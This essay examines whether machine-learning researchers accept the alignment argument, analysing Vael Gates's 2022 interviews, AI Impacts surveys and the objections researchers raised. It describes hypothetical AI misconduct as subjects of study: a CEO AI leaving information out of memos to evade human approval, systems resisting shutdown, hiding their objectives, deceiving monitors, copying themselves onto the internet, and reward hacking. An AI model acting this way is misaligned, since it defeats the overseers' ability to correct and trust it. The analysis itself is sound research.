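# Do machine-learning researchers accept that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise what their designers intended?

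## The argument and the forms in which researchers were asked to judge it

The alignment argument is that highly intelligent AI systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. It is central to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. Two projects have put this argument, or a similar one, to ordinary machine-learning researchers. Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, 92 were selected at random from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed authors at the same conferences since 2016. Researchers disagreed with one another in both projects, but Gates and AI Impacts asked different questions.

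Designers build a machine-learning system around an *objective*, the quantity that training maximises. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward, such as the score in a video game. Often nobody can measure what the designers want, so they choose a *proxy*, something measurable that partly matches it. According to Quanta Magazine, YouTube's recommendation system had viewing time as its objective, and users and computer scientists noticed that it seemed to raise viewing time by recommending ever more extreme videos, which the engineers probably never intended. The gap between the objective and the designers' goal is called *misspecification*. *Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, occurs when a system exploits that gap to score highly in a way the designers did not want.

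The worry is older than modern machine learning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity until unsaleable stock bankrupts its owner, and a machine that learns from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The best-known example came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 described a superintelligent robot that is given the goal of making paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory. The version that most survey respondents have read comes from *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. He was contributing to a discussion of Jaron Lanier's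 essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which dismissed fear of autonomous algorithms as a distraction from the physical devices that do the harm. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) points out that the discussion was partly a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, cited Wiener in an interview for *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

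### The steps of the argument

Gates put the argument to interviewees in a single sentence. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Designers cannot state in full what they want.
2. The system therefore optimises a proxy.
3. The harder the system optimises the proxy, the further the outcome departs from what the designers wanted.
4. Greater intelligence does not close the gap.
5. The result is dangerous.

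Russell holds that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat in a reward function, or even know what the right ones are. Dorsa Sadigh, who works on human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions, but that a car that gives this too much weight brakes until its passengers feel sick, or stops in a San Francisco street because a plastic bag is blowing about in front of it. Few people dispute that designers leave things out. It is an empirical question about engineering whether they will still leave out things that matter after years of testing and revision.

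*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that machines have no objectives of their own, so people must define objectives for them, and a poor definition leaves the machine with a proxy. The step from an incomplete statement to a proxy also relies on an empirical assumption, that a trained system optimises the objective it was trained on, or anything at all. Researchers call the problem of specifying the right objective *outer alignment*, and the problem of getting a system to follow a sound objective *inner alignment*. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used human evolution to illustrate the inner problem in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). Natural selection "trained" humans only for genetic fitness, but they came to value love, good food and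 fun, as their use of birth control shows. Natural selection is not much like an engineering team, but if the comparison is fair, even a perfect objective would not guarantee a system that pursues it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that harder optimisation widens the gap, which is not obvious. A proxy is usually chosen because it tracks the real goal, and for a while raising it improves the real goal too; *overoptimisation* means pushing the proxy past the point where that stops. Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom to show how it might stop. The broom's objective is worth 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own objective has more terms, and MIRI's transcript of the talk gives some examples: minus 10 if the workshop floods, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, and minus a million if somebody dies. Even a modest-looking goal would leave another problem, because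 the broom maximises its *expected* score. If it puts the chance of a full cauldron at 99.9% and has buckets to spare, it still gains a little by fetching more water in case there is a leak. A weak optimiser would never get that far. Whether real training produces anything so relentless, and when a given proxy starts to mislead, are empirical questions.

A highly intelligent system would very likely work out what its designers meant, but it might not act on that understanding. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that correctly predicts that people would disapprove of the outcome and goes ahead anyway, without ill will, because its formal objective does not include their disapproval. The scenario relies on Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) summarises as the view that any level of intelligence is compatible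 with any goal. This thesis implies only that a highly intelligent system could have the wrong goal. The alignment argument needs the stronger claim that such systems will have the wrong goal, which requires evidence about how developers actually train them, and in particular about whether training that makes a system better at understanding people also makes it act on what it understands.

Danger depends on facts outside the system: how much it controls, how fast it acts, and whether anyone notices in time. Wiener especially stressed speed. His bottle manufacturer fails because he learns of the problem too late. Wiener also compared people supervising a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no information about the position of his limbs.

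The word "exactly" in Gates's sentence deserves some suspicion, because hardly any engineered product does exactly what its designers had in mind. A researcher can therefore agree with the first half of the sentence for reasons that don't support the second. "Intended" is also ambiguous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith points out that the designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, did not foresee its every move but still intended it to play well. He also separates incompetence from misdirection. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed at the task its designers set, whereas the alignment argument concerns a system that succeeds at something else.

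### The CEO example

Gates illustrated the argument with a "CEO AI". The interviewer tells it to maximise profit, try not to exploit people, not run out of money and try to avoid side effects. As a reason to expect trouble, Gates then said that researchers currently find it technically hard to turn human values, preferences and intentions into mathematical formulations that a system can optimise, and may continue to. The question about the argument came next.

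Anyone building this CEO could read profit and cash in the bank from the accounts, but would need a proxy for exploitation, such as the number of complaints from staff plus a penalty for any wage below a legal minimum. A system that searches through business plans could then improve its score by treating people better, by moving the worst jobs to contractors, whose wages and complaints the firm does not record, or by making the complaints form hard to find. The last two are reward hacking. "Side effects" is even harder to specify, because almost every business decision affects somebody, and the builders have to say which effects count and against what baseline. They also have to put a number on "try" by deciding how much profit the system should give up to avoid a given amount of exploitation.

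A mediocre CEO AI would mostly copy existing firms, which stay within limits that nobody wrote into the objective. A better one would consider plans that no human manager has thought of, and that nobody has therefore thought to forbid. The example fits the claim that stronger optimisation widens the gap between the written objective and what the designers intended.

Giving the instruction in plain English does not remove the difficulty, even if the system is intelligent enough to know what "exploit" means. The developers still had to train it to follow instructions, which means scoring its attempts, and the score is again a proxy. It might be a much better proxy, however. The example does not show that the remaining gap between the score and what the developers intended would be large, so an interviewee who thought it would be small had a coherent reason to reject the argument.

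### Russell's version, and the separate claim about self-preservation

Russell's comment is more mathematical. The concern, he writes, is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means the expected utility of the results. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compares this to the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

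In a simple example, a factory has 100 units of money to divide between production, worker safety and waste treatment, so *n* is 3. The objective counts only production, so *k* is 1. The owner would like a split of 80, 10 and 10, but the best split by the stated objective is 100, 0 and 0. An optimiser that tries only small changes to current practice might stop at 85, 8 and 7, while a thorough one reaches that best split. Adding a rule that safety must receive at least 10 units protects safety but leaves waste treatment at zero.

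The toy case also shows why Russell wrote "often". Safety falls to zero because it competes with production for the same money. If safety cost nothing, the optimiser would have no reason to raise or lower it. Russell's conclusion depends on a link of this kind between the variables people mention and the ones they forget, and researchers have since tried to establish mathematically when that link holds.

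In the same passage, Russell makes a separate claim that any sufficiently capable system will favour actions that keep it running and bring it more computing power and material resources, because both help it succeed at its task. The point about omitted variables does not depend on this instrumental-incentives argument, since the factory optimiser gets the wrong answer without any representation of an off switch, and its owner can correct it afterwards. Nor does the instrumental-incentives argument depend on a mistaken objective, because even a system with a flawless objective would score lower if someone switched it off. The two claims are most alarming together, because nobody can easily fix a mistaken objective in a system that avoids shutdown.

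Self-preservation also follows only under certain conditions. Russell and his collaborators later studied an "off-switch game" in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel room for a woman whose preferences it does not know. The value to her lies somewhere between −40 and +60, with an average of +10. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average, while letting her veto the booking is worth 18, because she blocks it whenever she would dislike it. They proved that the robot generally does better by leaving her in charge, unless it is certain what she would do. So the unqualified 2014 statement about "any sufficiently capable intelligent system" is stronger than Russell's later work supports, since self-preservation depends in large part on whether designers build in that uncertainty.

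Some versions of the argument add that future systems would have an incentive to hide their true objective until people could no longer interfere. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) includes this idea under concern about catastrophe, which it describes as one of several aims that share the name "alignment". A researcher can accept that objectives are incomplete and still reject the claim about concealment.

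Gates asked about misspecification and instrumental incentives in separate questions, whereas AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had respondents rate a single passage from Russell that contained both claims. The organisers also replaced a clause in the passage with an ellipsis. In the fuller quotation that Soares used, that clause says the utility function is "presumably, specified by the human designer". The cut is minor, but the missing clause ties the argument to objectives that people write down and leaves open how it applies to goals a system picks up in training.

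### Four different questions

A researcher who has read either version can answer at least four questions about it.

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Gates's interviewees mostly used "valid" more loosely, to mean roughly "I find this convincing", which also depends on whether the premises are true. Two further questions are whether the problem is important and whether it is worth working on now. Importance depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. Whether the problem is worth working on now depends on timing, on whether useful work is possible yet, and on what else a researcher could be doing.

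AI Impacts asked its respondents whether Russell's argument "points at an important problem", with five answers from "No, not a real problem" to "Yes, among the most important problems in the field". It also asked how hard the problem is and how valuable work on it is today compared with other problems in AI. It did not ask how likely the argument is to be right, though the same survey did ask this about the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research. For that argument, respondents gave the chance that it is "broadly correct", in bands of about 20 percentage points. Yet in one summary of its survey findings, AI Impacts listed ratings of the importance of Russell's problem as evidence of broad support for the "premises and conclusions" of AI safety arguments. The ratings give some support for this reading, since respondents who thought the premises absurd would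 presumably have chosen "No, not a real problem", but those who thought the premises merely improbable might still have rated the problem as important.

A hypothetical computer-vision researcher who takes part in both projects agrees that powerful systems will be dangerous if designers must rely on proxies, strong optimisation pulls those proxies away from the real goal, and intelligence does not prevent this. She doubts the third premise, because she expects systems that learn from human writing to absorb most of what people leave unsaid, and she puts the chance that all three premises hold at one in ten. She considers a one-in-ten chance of losing control of such systems a very important problem. She would still not work on it, or advise a student to, because she thinks such systems are fifty years off and will have little in common with today's.

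Her answers are "yes", "probably not", "very" and "not yet". If Gates had asked her whether she found the argument convincing, she would have said no. In the AI Impacts survey of the same year, she would have been among both the 58% who rated the problem "very important" or higher and the 40% who rated work on it less valuable than work on other problems.

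## The 2022 interviews: how many found the argument valid

Gates counted 55 of the 97 interviewees as finding the alignment argument valid, which is 58% of those who answered. Another 40 did not find it valid, and 2 gave no answer. Many people called the argument valid at one point in the conversation and invalid at another. Gates counted all of them among the 55, and under a stricter rule those who found the argument valid are no longer a majority.

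### Who took part

Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, held the interviews over Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Eighty-six were part of an academic study that had gone through ethics review. Gates did the other eleven separately and soon published them as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Six of those eleven people came from the same two conferences as the main group. Gates chose the other five, who were mostly senior, because their opinions on safety seemed especially useful. These five had thought about alignment far more than the rest, but they can't have moved the result much. Without them, the share who found the argument valid would be between 56% and 61%, however they answered.

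Gates found the 92 conference researchers by emailing a random sample, but recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those emailed replied. The email offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI and the attitudes of colleagues. It did not mention AI safety, so researchers had little chance to decide whether to reply based on their opinion of the alignment argument. But Gates thought those who replied tended to be friendly, sociable people who had some time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money. Such people may also be more likely than most to agree with an interviewer, though nobody measured this.

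The interviewees' median age was about 30, estimated from graduation dates, and 87 (90%) were men. Sixty-six (68%) worked only in academia and 21 only in industry. Fifty-seven worked in the United States. There were 38 PhD students and 3 full professors. The median h-index was 8, which means eight papers with at least eight citations each. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of people near the start of a research career, and are weak evidence about the views of the heads of large laboratories.

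The interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and their script used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as its example of recent progress. When Gates (2022) presented interim results at Stanford in June, the interviews were already slightly out of date because several stronger systems had appeared in April and May. Gates also pointed out that Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period. Some interviewees mentioned the invasion, which may have made the world seem less stable to them and catastrophe easier to imagine.

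### How an interview went

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and began with easy questions. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Gates called these "my softball section" and asked about Duvenaud's research area and how he came to it. Gates then asked about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world would look like in 50 years or more, before moving on to the three core questions.

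Gates first asked whether and when advanced AI would arrive, meaning roughly systems able to replace all current human jobs, including a CEO's. Gates then gave the example of an AI CEO and asked about the alignment argument. For the instrumental-incentives argument, Gates used the AI CEO again, this time with plans that kept failing because people shut it down. If it needed human approval and the humans wanted a one-page memo, it could leave out some of the information and so get further with its goal. Gates also asked what the interviewee thought of this argument.

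The interviews were conversations, with no rating scale. Gates wanted to explore people's reasoning and often argued back. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang read the transcripts and tagged remarks by theme, with some help and corrections from Gates. One person could therefore receive several tags on the same question, including both "valid" and "invalid". Maheen Shermohammed, who did the statistical analysis, had to reduce these tags to a single answer for each person.

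### Counting the people who said both

Shermohammed counted anyone who called the argument valid at any point as finding it valid. She put everyone else who answered in the other group, including people who gave only uncertain or unusual replies. So the 40 people in that group may not all have rejected the argument.

In the same analysis, 58 people called the argument invalid at some point, but only 40 people never called it valid. So at least 18 of the 55 people behind the 58% figure, or nearly a third, called the argument valid at one point and invalid at another.

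At most 37 of the 95 people who answered (39%) called the argument valid and never invalid. The real number may well be lower, because anyone among the 40 with uncertain replies who gave no other kind of reply must be subtracted from the 37. Counting everyone who ever called the argument invalid as rejecting it would be no more arbitrary than Shermohammed's opposite rule, and would give a headline figure of 61% against.

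Which rule is fairer depends on why people gave both answers, and there seem to be at least two reasons. Some people probably changed their minds as they talked. Nine interviewees said that advanced AI would never arrive and also estimated when it would. In all four cases the team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation. If people moved in the same direction on the alignment argument, it is reasonable to use Shermohammed's rule, which records where they ended up. Nobody has published the same check for answers on that argument.

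Other people may have accepted only half of the sentence. When Gates put the instrumental-incentives argument to the Stanford audience, one person typed "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." An interviewee who answered the alignment question that way could easily have received both tags. Some interviewees objected that perfect alignment is not needed, and so more or less conceded that systems will miss their designers' exact intentions. Counting such people as accepting the argument would be hard to justify, because the danger is its conclusion.

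Without a breakdown of the mixed answers, it is safest to divide the interviewees into three groups: at most 39% consistently called the argument valid, 42% never did, and at least 19% gave mixed answers.

If the 95 people who answered were a simple random sample of researchers at these conferences, the 95% confidence interval around the lenient count's 58% would run from roughly 48% to 68%. So even the lenient count does not quite establish that more than half of the wider group would have agreed. For the strict count of 37, the interval would be roughly 29% to 49%. The choice of counting rule shifts the estimate by 19 percentage points, almost twice the margin of sampling error. Neither interval accounts for the people who never replied to the email.

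### Instrumental incentives, and whether advanced AI will come at all

Interviewees found the instrumental-incentives argument valid about as often. By the lenient rule, 55 found it valid, 36 did not, and 6 gave no answer. Fifty-one called it invalid at some point, so at least 15 called it valid at one point and invalid at another.

| Way of counting | Alignment argument (95 answers) | Instrumental-incentives argument (91 answers) |
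|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at least once | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |
| Called it invalid at least once | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |

These counts do not fit what Gates reported in June 2022, before the analysis was finished. Gates said then that researchers had been much less agreeable about instrumental incentives than about the earlier questions, partly because this argument implied that things really were dangerous. Gates may have been remembering how hard people argued, which the tags do not record. Some conversations never reached the last question, but only six people lack an answer, and counting all six as unconvinced would still leave 57% in favour.

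The two groups of 55 only partly overlap. Among the 68 academics who answered both questions, only 44% found both arguments valid, even by the lenient rule. The overlap matters because the two arguments are most alarming together. Gates treated agreement with both as the better measure of sympathy for the case for AI risk, considering it more robust than either answer alone.

Answers to both questions were also associated with whether interviewees expected advanced AI. Seventy-three of the 97 (75%) said at some point that it would arrive. Of those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years, and 18% later than that, with some giving more than one answer. A further 28% gave a very wide range.

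In the analysis, expecting advanced AI and accepting the alignment argument have a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because both answers are coded as yes or no, the underlying counts can be worked out from the correlation, and only one set fits. Among people who answered the alignment question, 46 of the 72 who expected advanced AI (64%) found the argument valid, compared with 6 of the 20 who did not expect it (30%). For instrumental incentives, the correlation is 0.27, which corresponds to 49 of 72 (68%) and 6 of 17 (35%).

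In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a later post about the same data, Gates concluded that expecting advanced AI is "approximately a prerequisite" for being concerned about AI risk. The same claim about accepting the alignment argument would be slightly too strong, because six people accepted it without expecting the systems it describes. They were being consistent, since the argument is about what highly intelligent systems would do if somebody built them. Still, 14 of the 40 people who did not find the argument valid thought that such systems would never exist. At least some of them may have been rejecting the premise that these systems will exist, without having a particular view about whether a superhuman CEO would follow instructions.

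### What could have distorted the count

Besides stating the argument, Gates gave interviewees a reason to believe it (human values are hard to put into mathematical form) and no reason to doubt it, then contested many of their objections. For example, when people said that humans could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates often replied that a system with human-level intelligence might anticipate this and copy itself onto the internet.

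Gates was open about wanting to persuade. The notes to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* compare the interviewer's work to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and suggest that a friendly manner and signs of status helped. The team later built the *AI Risk Discussions website* partly so that people could forward it to technical researchers. The 58% is therefore best read as the share who agreed, at least briefly, while talking to a well-informed and likeable advocate. Many of them are unlikely to have had a settled opinion beforehand, since only 41% of interviewees had heard of AI alignment.

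This probably pushed agreement up, but how much is unknown because no comparison group heard the argument from a sceptic or read it on their own. The pressure cannot have been overwhelming, because 58 people told Gates at some point that the argument was wrong.

The interviewer could skip questions, but 95 of the 97 interviewees have an answer on the alignment argument, so selective asking can hardly explain the result. Selective asking is a serious problem for the question of whether interviewees would work on alignment, which has only 55 answers. Gates tended not to ask that question of people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never happen, to spare them frustration.

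The tagging is a bigger worry. Huang did most of it alone and could see everything else an interviewee had said while deciding whether a remark amounted to "valid". Gates corrected some tags without checking them all, and the team described the process as somewhat haphazard. The analysis includes no measure of how often a second reader would have chosen the same tag. Tagging errors could erase the lenient majority, because the share would fall below half if Huang had wrongly credited just eight of the 55 people with accepting the argument. Errors in the other direction are just as possible. Anyone who doubts the tags can check them against the anonymised transcripts that 83 interviewees agreed to let Gates share.

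### Later studies

No later study appears to have asked machine-learning researchers about Gates's sentence, so we can't tell directly how opinion on it has changed since ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which repeated the 2022 survey's questions about Russell's version. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) compares itself with Gates's project, but its 17 interviewees were AI safety experts, and the interviewer avoided the details of particular philosophical arguments.

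The most closely related study is a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of Gates's interviews, then reworked nine of them into statements for people to rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 1,090 people who received the survey, 111 responded. Most people on the mailing list were NeurIPS authors, though about 9% of respondents were safety researchers.

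None of the nine statements in Field's survey was that systems will fail to optimise what their designers intended, but two concern the instrumental-incentives argument. 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. The gap between Gates's 60% and Field's 51% is not evidence of a decline, because Field's respondents could choose a neutral answer, had nobody arguing with them, and were rating a stronger claim, that a drive will emerge spontaneously rather than that a system would have an incentive if it planned ahead. The 51% falls between Gates's lenient and strict counts, which is about where one might expect it to be when people have to give a single answer.

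## The objections interviewees raised and the replies to them

*Interviews* lists five reasons that were common among the 58 interviewees who rejected the alignment argument at some point: developers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work, humans have alignment problems too, developers will test systems before releasing them, nobody will design the objective in a way that causes the problem, and perfect alignment is not needed. Seventeen people said they were more worried about misuse, and 11 said other large-scale risks were worse.

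Many interviewees improvised their answers. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that most interviewees hadn't thought much about the world 50 years from now. The conference researchers also generally argued less carefully than the five people Gates had picked for their opinions on safety. So it is fairer to judge the objections in a stronger form than an interviewee could produce in a few minutes.

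Gates's team published replies as well. *AI Safety Arguments* introduces an online guide to objections and counterarguments, based mostly on Gates's interviews. Lukas Trötzmüller, who wrote the guide, had also interviewed 22 members of the effective altruism movement, which has long been interested in AI risk. He chose people who doubted either the risk or the value of working on it.

### What each objection denies

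| Objection | Step it denies | Will systems miss the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal development will solve it | That designers cannot state what they want, or that intelligence does not close the gap | No, not by the time they are highly intelligent |
| Humans have alignment problems too | The danger | Yes |
| Developers will test systems first | The danger | Yes, in early versions |
| Nobody will design the objective that way | That the system optimises a misleading proxy | Usually no |
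| Perfect alignment is not needed | The danger, and sometimes that harder optimisation widens the gap | Yes, slightly |
| Misuse is worse | None | Says nothing either way |
| Other large-scale risks are worse | None | Says nothing either way |

In three of the five direct objections, interviewees accepted that systems will miss their designers' exact intentions and denied only that this is dangerous. This doesn't show that most of the 58 people reasoned this way, because it counts objections rather than people. Gates's team also warned that the "normal development" category covered a very mixed set of remarks, and the category about objectives included both people who expected no misspecification and people who expected it to be harmless.

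### Normal development will solve it

A developer has a commercial reason to fix an AI assistant that misreads its users, and will have better tools for doing so as AI improves. A computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), who "completely" agreed with the alignment argument, still expected market pressure to work this way for interpretability, the study of what a trained network is computing. Researchers neglect it as long as performance keeps rising, but "once you hit a wall, things come back to interpretability."

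Gates (2022), in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, called this objection "a point of confusion" and doubted that AI companies have the right economic incentives. The neuroscientist had similarly complained that companies make a lot of money from small performance gains over their competitors, and that most papers at the major conferences report such gains without examining the networks that produce them. Commercial pressure also corrects only the faults that customers can see. A customer notices if an assistant books the wrong flight, but may well be pleased with a false answer that is confident and flattering.

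Developers have made progress since 2022. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". The problem can still be unsolved if this good behaviour depends on people being able to check the models' work, which will get harder as the work gets more difficult.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic than most of his field. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from ours. But he also said that fixes are awkward because a company releases a single model that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect how well it meets the others.

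The disagreement depends partly on whether normal development includes work like that of Shah's team, which works on safety full-time. If it does, the objection amounts to a prediction that researchers will solve the problem because some of them took it seriously. That is no reason to think the argument was wrong, and it would be a bad reason for everyone to leave the work to somebody else. Many interviewees did assume that society, the leading companies or governments were dealing with the problem, or would in time.

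### Humans have alignment problems too

One objection is that a misaligned AI system is one more unreliable agent, and could do no more harm than people already do to one another. Employers routinely hire people whose goals differ from their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem: a principal delegates work to an agent who has different interests and whom the principal can't fully monitor. Contracts, audits, courts and elections keep the damage tolerable.

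Alignment researchers make the same comparison. In Imbue's *Podcast episode 10* (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studies misspecified objectives mathematically, discusses AI safety as a principal-agent problem and compares it to chief executives' pay. A board might pay its chief executive in shares because the share price is easier to measure than good stewardship. She may then cut maintenance that would only have benefited the company after she left. As the objectors point out, most companies survive such decisions.

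Gates gave three replies. First, most people have far less power than a very advanced AI system might have. Second, humans share a biology and have broadly similar upbringings, while designers could end up with AI systems whose values are much more alien. Third, we have the chance to align AI systems because we are creating them. The third reply is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous than people.

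The reply about alien values looks weaker now that the leading systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want after ideal reflection with what a median human would want, and says the choice between them would be close. This is one researcher's impression of one model, but few people would have said it about any system in 2022.

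The reply about power is stronger. A thousand human managers make different mistakes, and some of them notice the others', but a thousand copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake at once, possibly without any of them detecting it.

David Duvenaud, the machine-learning researcher whose interview Gates published under his name, gave a reason to doubt that human misalignment is tolerable. He told Gates that runaway governments and social movements are already "pretty much as dangerous as they need to be to permanently ruin human civilization", citing the Soviet Union and the Cultural Revolution. In his opinion, only the incompetence of such governments has saved us. If he is right, the claim that AI will be no worse than people is not very reassuring. A competent AI system serving a bad government would also remove the incompetence that he thinks has protected us.

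It remains unclear whether checks that work between people of roughly equal ability would work on a much more capable agent. An auditor can catch a dishonest manager because she understands the business about as well as he does.

### Developers will test systems before releasing them

Some interviewees objected that developers of advanced AI would test and fix their systems as other engineers do. Engineers expect early versions to fail, and in the June talk Gates described the usual method as trying a system, fixing it if it doesn't work and sending it out again.

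Gates mainly answered with the instrumental-incentives argument, and told the Stanford audience that the question about it was asked for this purpose. If a faulty system resists shutdown, "we may only have one shot". This reply can persuade only people who accept that argument, because anyone who thinks the owners of a faulty system will be able to switch it off has no reason to give up the objection.

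Some other replies don't assume self-preservation. One is that tests only sample a system's behaviour. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that could still mean almost 300 failures a day. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but not for a system that can move a company's money.

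The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The neuroscientist gave the example of adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network give a bizarre answer, even though the same network may do well on ordinary test images. This made the neuroscientist worry that such systems are "not really doing what we think they're doing". Testing on more ordinary images would not have revealed this problem.

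Motives are even harder to test. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, Cotra, who studies AI risk, said she didn't yet know what tests would convince her that a model had a "sufficiently deeply rooted motivation" not to try to escape human control. A system that wanted to escape would have reason to behave well while anyone was watching, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of its motives. Researchers have since run experiments to study what tests fail to detect.

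*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends the idea that good behaviour in familiar situations carries over to unfamiliar ones. The author tested Claude on ethical dilemmas and found that it seemed to understand harmlessness and obeying the law, rather than relying on separate rules of thumb. The author also questions Soares's comparison with evolution. Most people still want children, and many want their own rather than those of a genetically superior sperm donor, so humans may have kept more of evolution's objective than the comparison suggests. The author calls the evidence about Claude anecdotal, and it comes from a system much weaker than those the argument is about.

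Some interviewees instead relied on control after release, expecting a second AI system to monitor the first. Gates welcomed oversight but thought a system might deceive its overseer if it reasoned better than the overseer did. A few people suggested not telling the system that anyone could shut it down. Gates expected it to find out anyway, since it would see other machines being switched off. Michael Littman, another interviewee Gates named, was still confident three years later: "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025). This is true of a program whose owner reviews what it does, but less obviously true of Gates's hypothetical CEO AI, which has been put in charge.

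### Nobody will design the objective that way

The neuroscientist found it "pretty ridiculous" that a company would have its robot CEO maximise profit rather than happiness within the company or the wider population. The general objection is that the examples that make the alignment argument sound convincing depend on a foolish designer, and that people able to build such a powerful system will not be foolish.

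But happiness, like exploitation, has to be measured by a proxy. If the company used a staff survey, the CEO could raise the average by dismissing the unhappiest employees. The neuroscientist saw this difficulty too, and added that "very simplified objective functions produce pathological consequences" in large and complex systems. The neuroscientist also doubted that a society, or even one corporation, could agree on what the objective should be. Gates thought it might be hard to align an AI system with even one person.

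A better version of the objection is that a system does not need a fixed objective. In the questions after the Stanford talk, Gates described systems that are uncertain about their goals and so have a reason to ask people what they want, like Russell's robot with the hotel booking. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed building guardrails into the system's objectives. Such designs would address the complaint that nobody can write everything down in advance. They leave other questions open, such as whom the system should ask, how it should combine conflicting answers, and whether people can answer quickly enough to keep up with it.

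Designing the objective more carefully also leaves the inner alignment problem unsolved, because the network may learn something other than the objective developers specify. Anyone who objects that developers will choose a sensible objective still needs a reason to expect the network to learn what the developers meant.

### Perfect alignment is not needed

This objection deserves the most attention because the interviewees who raised it accepted that every system will miss its designers' intentions by some amount, and questioned only why a small miss should matter.

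The factory example, in which the owner wants to split 100 units of money 80, 10 and 10 between production, worker safety and waste treatment, shows when it does. One way to represent her preferences is

*U* = 0.8 ln *p* + 0.1 ln *s* + 0.1 ln *w*

where *p*, *s* and *w* are the amounts spent on production, safety and waste treatment, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that each extra unit spent on something is worth less than the one before. With these weights, her ideal split is exactly 80, 10 and 10.

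Suppose the designers make a mistake that leads to a bad split of the budget. The loss can be measured as the part of the budget the owner would be willing to give up to have the rest spent correctly.

| Mistake in the objective | Resulting split | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08 | 84, 8, 8 | 0.6 units |
| Weights of 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06 | 88, 6, 6 | 2.6 units |
| Only production counts, weak optimiser | 85, 8, 7 | 0.9 units |
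| Only production counts, thorough optimiser | 100, 0, 0 | The whole budget |
| Waste treatment left out, thorough optimiser | 89, 11, 0 | The whole budget |
| Waste treatment left out, but the law requires at least 5 units | 84, 11, 5 | 2.0 units |

The first two rows support the objectors. When the designers underweight safety and waste treatment by a fifth, the owner loses barely half a unit. Near the best split, a unit moved from safety to production is worth almost as much in its new place, so small errors cause little loss. Doubling the error in the weights more than quadruples the loss, but it is still only 2.6 units.

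Leaving waste treatment out of the objective is different, because a thorough optimiser then devotes nothing to it. Waste treatment accounts for only a tenth of what the owner wants, but under these preferences no amount of production makes up for having none. An owner who could tolerate having none would lose less. The two rows in which only production counts have the same mistaken objective, but the owner loses 0.9 units with the weak optimiser and everything with the thorough one. So experience with weak systems can make an inadequate objective look good enough.

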